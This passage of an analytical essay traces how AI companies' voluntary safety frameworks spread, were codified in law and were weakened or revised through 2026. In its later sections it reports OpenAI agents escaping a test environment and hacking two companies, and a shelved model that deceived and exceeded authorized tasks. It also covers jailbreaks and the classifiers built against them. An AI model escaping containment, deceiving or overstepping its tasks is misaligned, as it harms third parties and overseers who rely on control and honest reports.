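METR saw voluntary policies as a first step that cautious companies could take themselves and as practice for later regulation, but did not expect them to be enough. It also foresaw that cautious companies might slow down while others rushed ahead, so it suggested that a company could sometimes keep going if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

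### From one company to twelve

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. When METR first compared the policies in August 2024, it had three to study. Amodei's "all" was therefore an exaggeration, though Anthropic's two main rivals had followed within eight months.

Most of the others followed a government deadline. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Anthropic's example probably wasn't the main cause, because so many companies published within a few weeks of each other, nearly a year and a half after its policy appeared. The pattern resembles the late jumps in automatic braking before carmakers'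 promised deadline, and suggests the Seoul promise mattered a good deal.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with frameworks by December 2025, including Anthropic. Four more companies had joined the Seoul promise by then, bringing the number of signatories to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including France's Mistral and three Chinese companies, Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents that did not cover severe risks in the same way. So 60 percent of the signatories had kept the promise to publish, but none of the Chinese companies had.

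### What the laws took over

Governments then began to require frameworks, as Anthropic and METR had hoped:

| Rule | What it took over | What it left to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers must publish a framework, explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow what they wrote | Where to set the thresholds, which safeguards to use and whether to pause |
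| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers must publish and follow a framework, much as in California | Much the same as in California |
| The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not reached, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | How much risk is acceptable, and whether to sign the code at all |

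Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that under California's law, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law applies in full only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine would cost such a company less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

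The European code differs in that it is tied to law. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose models pose systemic risks, and signing the code is one way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

Neither American law includes the promise to pause, the most demanding part of Anthropic's original policy. Two earlier bills would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025.

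Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later joined Anthropic, thinks it is much easier to pass a law requiring something companies already do. When these laws passed, companies were already publishing frameworks, but none had paused development because of a framework. This fits the third view, that organizations matter when rule-makers follow them, but it also means that a company can hardly expect a law to require a sacrifice the company has only promised to make.

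### What changed inside Anthropic

Anthropic also hoped that the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. Karnofsky, who has worked mainly on the policy at Anthropic since January 2025, thinks this worked best against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. He believes the company would not resist them as well as it now does without something very like the policy.

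The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block help with chemical or biological weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a prototype cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24 percent.

Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Deploying them then took work from many departments. Engineers had to build them into the product and keep their running costs low, while other staff handled complaints and exemption requests from customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked. The companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Because resistance to jailbreaks was a declared company goal, the people in charge could insist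 on it when busy colleagues had other priorities. But Karnofsky isn't sure that it was worth the effort.

The results for security were more mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights of a large model. Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from duller measures that protect against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the level 3 standard was meant to stop skilled employees who had permission to use the weights. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from that standard.

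Karnofsky helped to invent this kind of policy, so he has reason to think well of it. But he also led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the pause commitment, and he says openly what he thinks the old version did badly. His account of the classifiers is plausible because it explains how the policy changed particular decisions.

The harm the classifiers prevented is much harder to estimate. Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from its newest model was low. By February 2026 it still couldn't show that the risk was high. As with recombinant DNA, the precaution addressed a danger that nobody could measure.

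### How much credit Anthropic deserves

Rivals knew about Anthropic's policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on that policy. But several other organizations were also pushing the companies to adopt such frameworks.

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection to test their models for biological, cyber and other dangers and to protect unreleased weights. Anthropic acknowledged that its level 2 measures for releasing models overlapped substantially with these commitments. Its policy mainly added the link between a model's capabilities and stricter safeguards, and the promise to pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

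METR was also promoting that link. It wrote in its 2023 proposal that it was consulting several parties and hoped more than one developer would have a policy within a few months. If Anthropic had declined, METR could have continued its work with others. Only five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was working on one too. That was enough time to react to Anthropic, but OpenAI may have started earlier.

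Governments were discussing similar ideas. Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for the approach in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to a British request for companies' safety policies. Google DeepMind later described its own framework as informed by the wider discussion of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who later wrote SB 53, announced an AI safety bill six days before Anthropic published its policy.

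Without Anthropic, some other company would probably have published a safety framework within months, perhaps a year at most. METR looks harder to replace, because it had worked out the idea and was offering it to more than one company. Similarly, Vattenfall's engineers did early work on the seat belt that reached the public through Volvo.

Anthropic's larger contribution may have been to try the idea out. By the Seoul summit, officials could point to companies that already had such policies, which made it difficult for others to call the request impractical. METR had predicted in 2023 that companies' practices, and the people who had carried them out, would be valuable to regulators. Anthropic had described its policy as a prototype for regulation, and stressed later that year that the policy was not an alternative to regulation. No known record shows whether the Seoul promise or the later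 laws would have taken another year without a working example. If they would have, Anthropic's effect on the field was much larger than its lead of a few months suggests.

### Copying a document and copying a practice

Writing a framework takes staff time, but delaying a valuable model could cost a company far more, so rivals might copy the document and leave out the costly parts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

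The documents differ in what they promise. METR found that all 12 documents described safeguards for releasing models and 11 covered the security of weights, but only nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. The counts reflect only whether a subject appears and don't measure how firmly the company commits itself. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause.

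Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, based largely on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 percent. In a strong race to the top, most companies should have been much closer to that figure. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but the 54 percent figure reflects only what AI companies' own frameworks already include.

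Copying can also lower standards. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure a model's risk relative to models their competitors have released, so one company's dangerous model could make the next one look acceptable. To prevent this, Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other companies' language models from the comparison.

#### What companies could show they had done

The most complete study of company practice is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examined the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and gave a point only if the company's public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

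The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. This is one of the more expensive commitments, so the result fits the view that incentives determine what companies do.

But the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some also develop few models of their own. Actual compliance was therefore probably higher than the scores. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell which measures the companies would have taken anyway, so even a perfect score would not prove that the commitments had changed anything.

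Outsiders know even less about whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says outside assessments remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standard external audits.

There is some evidence that a costly safeguard spread. Anthropic reports that other companies have adopted classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own, but it is unclear whether they did so because of Anthropic. OpenAI introduced a monitor for dangerous biological requests with its o3 model in April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, so OpenAI wasn't copying that launch. It could have drawn on the plans for real-time classifiers that Anthropic published in October 2024, or reached the same solution independently, since both companies were worried about the same danger.

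#### Changes that readers may miss

Companies can also rewrite a framework after others have copied it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes to those commitments weakened or removed them. That figure may be somewhat high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. An AI system first classified the changes, and only Zhu checked its work.

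For 64 percent of the significant changes, companies' own accounts of their revisions did not make clear which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30 percent if a vague mention counts as disclosure. By the stricter standard, companies failed to identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. California requires a company to justify a revised framework, and the European code requires it to send each update to the EU's AI Office, but Zhu points out that neither requires a list of what changed.

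## Whether AI companies' safety commitments have held under competition

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic openly made its largest revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The third version removed the commitment to pause training or delay a release if safeguards weren't ready. That commitment had never forced a pause, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it under heavy commercial pressure. Ford stopped advertising safety in 1956 but kept fitting the safety equipment. Anthropic similarly kept its existing safeguards but dropped a promise about later ones, which were likely to cost far more.

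### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. The two differ most for AI that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model present a strong argument that it would not significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe, even in the hands of a leading state's spies or the company's own chief executive. Regardless of what competitors do, Anthropic promises only steps in that direction, such as research into better security and a log of all critical development work, which AI would check for suspicious behaviour.

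Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Other goals were easier. One, which it had met by April, required only that it launch some security research projects.

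Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if these pose significantly more risk than the public ones. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company claims it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals their makers didn't intend) that it has failed to notice. It claims only that, if they did, catastrophic harm was "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

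Some of Anthropic's commitments stayed binding. The company must maintain its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, let staff report violations anonymously, and pay for an outside review of its procedures about once a year. It can't use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. But it has to have outside experts review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version.

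Anthropic also still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. The promises don't cover the case people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. This roughly matches the earlier models of races, in which a team's caution often depended on its lead or on its rivals' promises.

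### The earlier escape clauses

The old promise also had exceptions. The 2023 policy's exception covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version, from October 2024, had a broader one. Under it, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

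Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. In their view, the starting point has changed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), also points out that the old exception applied when a rival was reaching a threshold unsafely, but Anthropic may now be the first to cross one.

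Anthropic's old policy also set a threshold at the point where a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that the new model would sabotage its work, so it had done some of what the threshold would have required. Still, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned the threshold was badly drawn or because a model was about to cross it.

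Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. This strengthened the policy, because managers no longer have the final say on who checks their work. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new biological weapons, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

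### The case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would eventually have had to stop work to keep its old promise. People understood the promise's higher levels to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach those levels within two years. When Anthropic announced the change, it noted that RAND, a research organization, had judged the strictest such security standard "currently not possible". Keeping the promise might therefore have meant pausing for years.

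Anthropic argues that during such a pause the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its policy describes this as a collective action problem. Karnofsky doesn't quite agree, because he thinks some companies close behind would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and wouldn't want a general slowdown even if they could have one. They would be like the firms in the two-firm game for which the safeguard costs more than 6, which prefer that nobody fits it. If he is right, a good example won't change their behavior, and only a law or some other penalty will.

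Karnofsky's other main argument is that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a ruinous pause, so staff were under great pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think their conclusions were unreasonable, though he was working on the policy at the time. Boeing had a similar incentive when it rated the hazard from MCAS, but after the crashes Congress kept the rules that depended on such ratings and told the regulator to check the manufacturer's assumptions. Anthropic could have asked outsiders to decide when a model had crossed a threshold, although they would have had to rely on the same inconclusive tests.

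Karnofsky doubts that a pause by Anthropic would have warned the world, because the tests can't show whether the risk is high or low, and a company that stops on such evidence may seem to be raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have moved others to act. They are less worried than some people about losing that signal, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

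### The case against

Many people had believed the promise. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing "are very clear". Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

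Critics also argue more generally that if a company can cancel a commitment as soon as it becomes expensive, the commitment shows only what the company intends today. Mowshowitz writes that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". Job applicants may rely on a commitment when choosing an employer, and legislators when deciding whether a law is needed.

Anthropic benefited from being trusted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive writes that many of the people it hired joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for a safeguard to spread, though the claim rests on his own experience. His account also strengthens the critics' case, because if the promise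 to pause attracted some of those recruits, Anthropic benefited from the promise without ever pausing.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. He thinks the company was right to drop it, but that people should hold it accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to break the promise. His larger worry is that the company can now excuse almost any risk by pointing to a worse rival.

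Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, were also negative at first. They later came to prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow, and thought the Risk Reports and the Roadmap made up for some of what Anthropic had removed. But they expect the company to be more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adding similar reports. They wish Anthropic had committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They think whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

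#### The November statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

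The signers disagree about much else. Nate Soares wants AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon is known for wanting it to go faster. Some have worked for or founded other AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. They single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company, and they don't claim that its rivals are safer. Their charge that it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" doesn't fit the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. Zhu's study of silent revisions suggests the charge may be fair for some smaller changes.

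### A six-week delay

Twelve days later Anthropic announced a training delay, although it no longer promised such delays. It put back the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

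*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing the latest model. Lotz is probably right that the delay is in training, since *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the same account. Johnson also quotes Amodei on what seem to be separate delays, in which Anthropic held back new models from general release until it improved the classifiers that block misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model.

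Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But outsiders can't check when training would otherwise have begun, and a company can more easily delay for six weeks when it chooses than stop indefinitely under a rule it wrote years before. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that seriously hurt the company, but this delay probably doesn't qualify.

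Investors didn't seem to object to the six-week delay, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Other news may have contributed, including rumours that the company had found a way to break encryption. Ford's managers concluded that safety was costing them sales although the figures didn't show it, and AI executives may similarly overestimate what a short delay would cost. The rise in the share price is much weaker evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause.

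### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies had already made their promises depend on what competitors did. OpenAI reserved the right, in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind partly anticipated Anthropic's division between company plans and industry recommendations, because its 2025 framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company might adopt them only if other developers did the same.

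These conditions only partly remove the danger that Stelling and colleagues saw in measuring a model against its rivals. Each company could still keep safeguards slightly better than the previous company's and truthfully say that it had added little to the existing risk.

OpenAI acted more cautiously in 2026 than this clause might suggest. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that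 the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

OpenAI shelved a finished model while rivals were releasing theirs, which was costly. But customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it. Chemical companies likewise had commercial reasons to avoid the explosions that Responsible Care may have prevented. A stricter test would be whether a company holds back a model that works well for paying customers and is dangerous only to other people. Anthropic's delayed releases come closer to that test, since it was waiting for better classifiers against misuse.

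### The government steps in

By the summer of 2026, AI companies faced pressure from the government as well as from competitors. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, the disclosure pushed the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

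On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an analysis in Lawfare that October described the result as licensing in practice.

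The June order put Anthropic at a disadvantage because for 19 days it couldn't sell its best models while its rivals could go on selling theirs. A 30-day review that applied to every company would not put a careful one at a disadvantage. If companies come to think that revealing a danger invites an order like the one in June, they will have a reason to look less hard for dangers or say less about them. The Information reported in November that the government had also refused to release information about its testing framework. AI companies therefore can't build to its standard, whereas an aircraft maker can read the FAA's rules before it designs anything.

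By 1976 scientists had given the NIH detailed rules to enforce. It is unclear whether American officials used the AI companies' own thresholds in the same way. A better parallel is the use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who can examine a company's models much as its employees do. Anthropic committed to these on its own in September and has since brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Amodei writes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The evaluators resemble the teams that INPO sends into nuclear plants, but INPO has the backing of insurers and a regulator.

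More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July urging Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic supported the petition, and Amodei and several other founders signed it, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made much the same point by February, according to Semafor.

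In November Amodei proposed that a federal law could block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching safeguards. His proposal is close to the promise Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, but it would bind everyone. This fits the company's argument that the promise made sense only if others kept it too. It also partly answers Williams and Freund, who had complained that a company making this argument should push harder for regulation.

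### How well the older cases fit AI

The older cases are a fairly good guide to safeguards that cost money but cause little delay. Anthropic's early classifiers were a heavier burden than seat belts would have been for Ford, but a company can reduce such burdens with better engineering and pass the remaining costs on to customers. The older cases are a weaker guide to long pauses, because a company that pauses may lose its place in the market. The nearest precedent is the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, but that was short and narrow, and few people stood to lose much money.

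AI also develops faster. In the opening example, a company that fitted a safeguard five years early for a tenth of users prevented 500 deaths. If its rivals were only three months behind, it would prevent 25. A short lead could still matter a great deal if a dangerous ability appeared during it. Evidence also goes out of date sooner. Volvo's study of 28,000 accidents stayed useful for years because people kept crashing in much the same way. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with biological work, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

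Only a few companies build the most capable models, which should make agreement easier. The carmakers' promise on automatic braking covered nearly the whole American market, and the cars it left out could do only limited harm. But the leading AI companies would also have to worry about Chinese developers of freely downloadable models, who are catching up.

Visible harm led OpenAI to pause training, much as it had led the nuclear utilities to found INPO. Catastrophes that nobody has yet seen are harder to act on. Recombinant DNA is the best comparison for these, although its danger proved small. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argues that Anthropic has focused too much on such catastrophes from the start and neglected the harm current models do, such as ordinary chatbot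 errors. Seat belts are a better comparison for these errors, because a company that makes its chatbot less error-prone protects its own users whatever its rivals do.

The greatest difference is that one careless developer might cause a disaster for everyone. A driver in a Volvo with a good belt was safer even if GM fitted none. Suppose instead that five developers each have some chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The percentages here are invented:

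| Situation | Chance of a catastrophe that year |
|---|---|
| All five have a 2% chance | 9.6% |
| One of them pauses, which cuts its own chance to zero | 7.8% |
| Four have a 2% chance and a careless one has 20% | 26.2% |
| One of the four careful developers pauses | 24.7% |
| Nobody pauses, but a careful developer's example cuts the careless one's chance to 15% | 21.6% |

A pause by one careful developer helps in both cases, but it removes only a small part of the danger when another developer is careless. For Anthropic's argument to hold, its staying in the race has to make the others safer by enough to outweigh the risk from its own models. With these numbers, it would have to cut the careless developer's chance from 20 percent to below about 18.4 percent. But the company's presence may also make its rivals hurry, which would raise their chances. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also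 accelerates the field".
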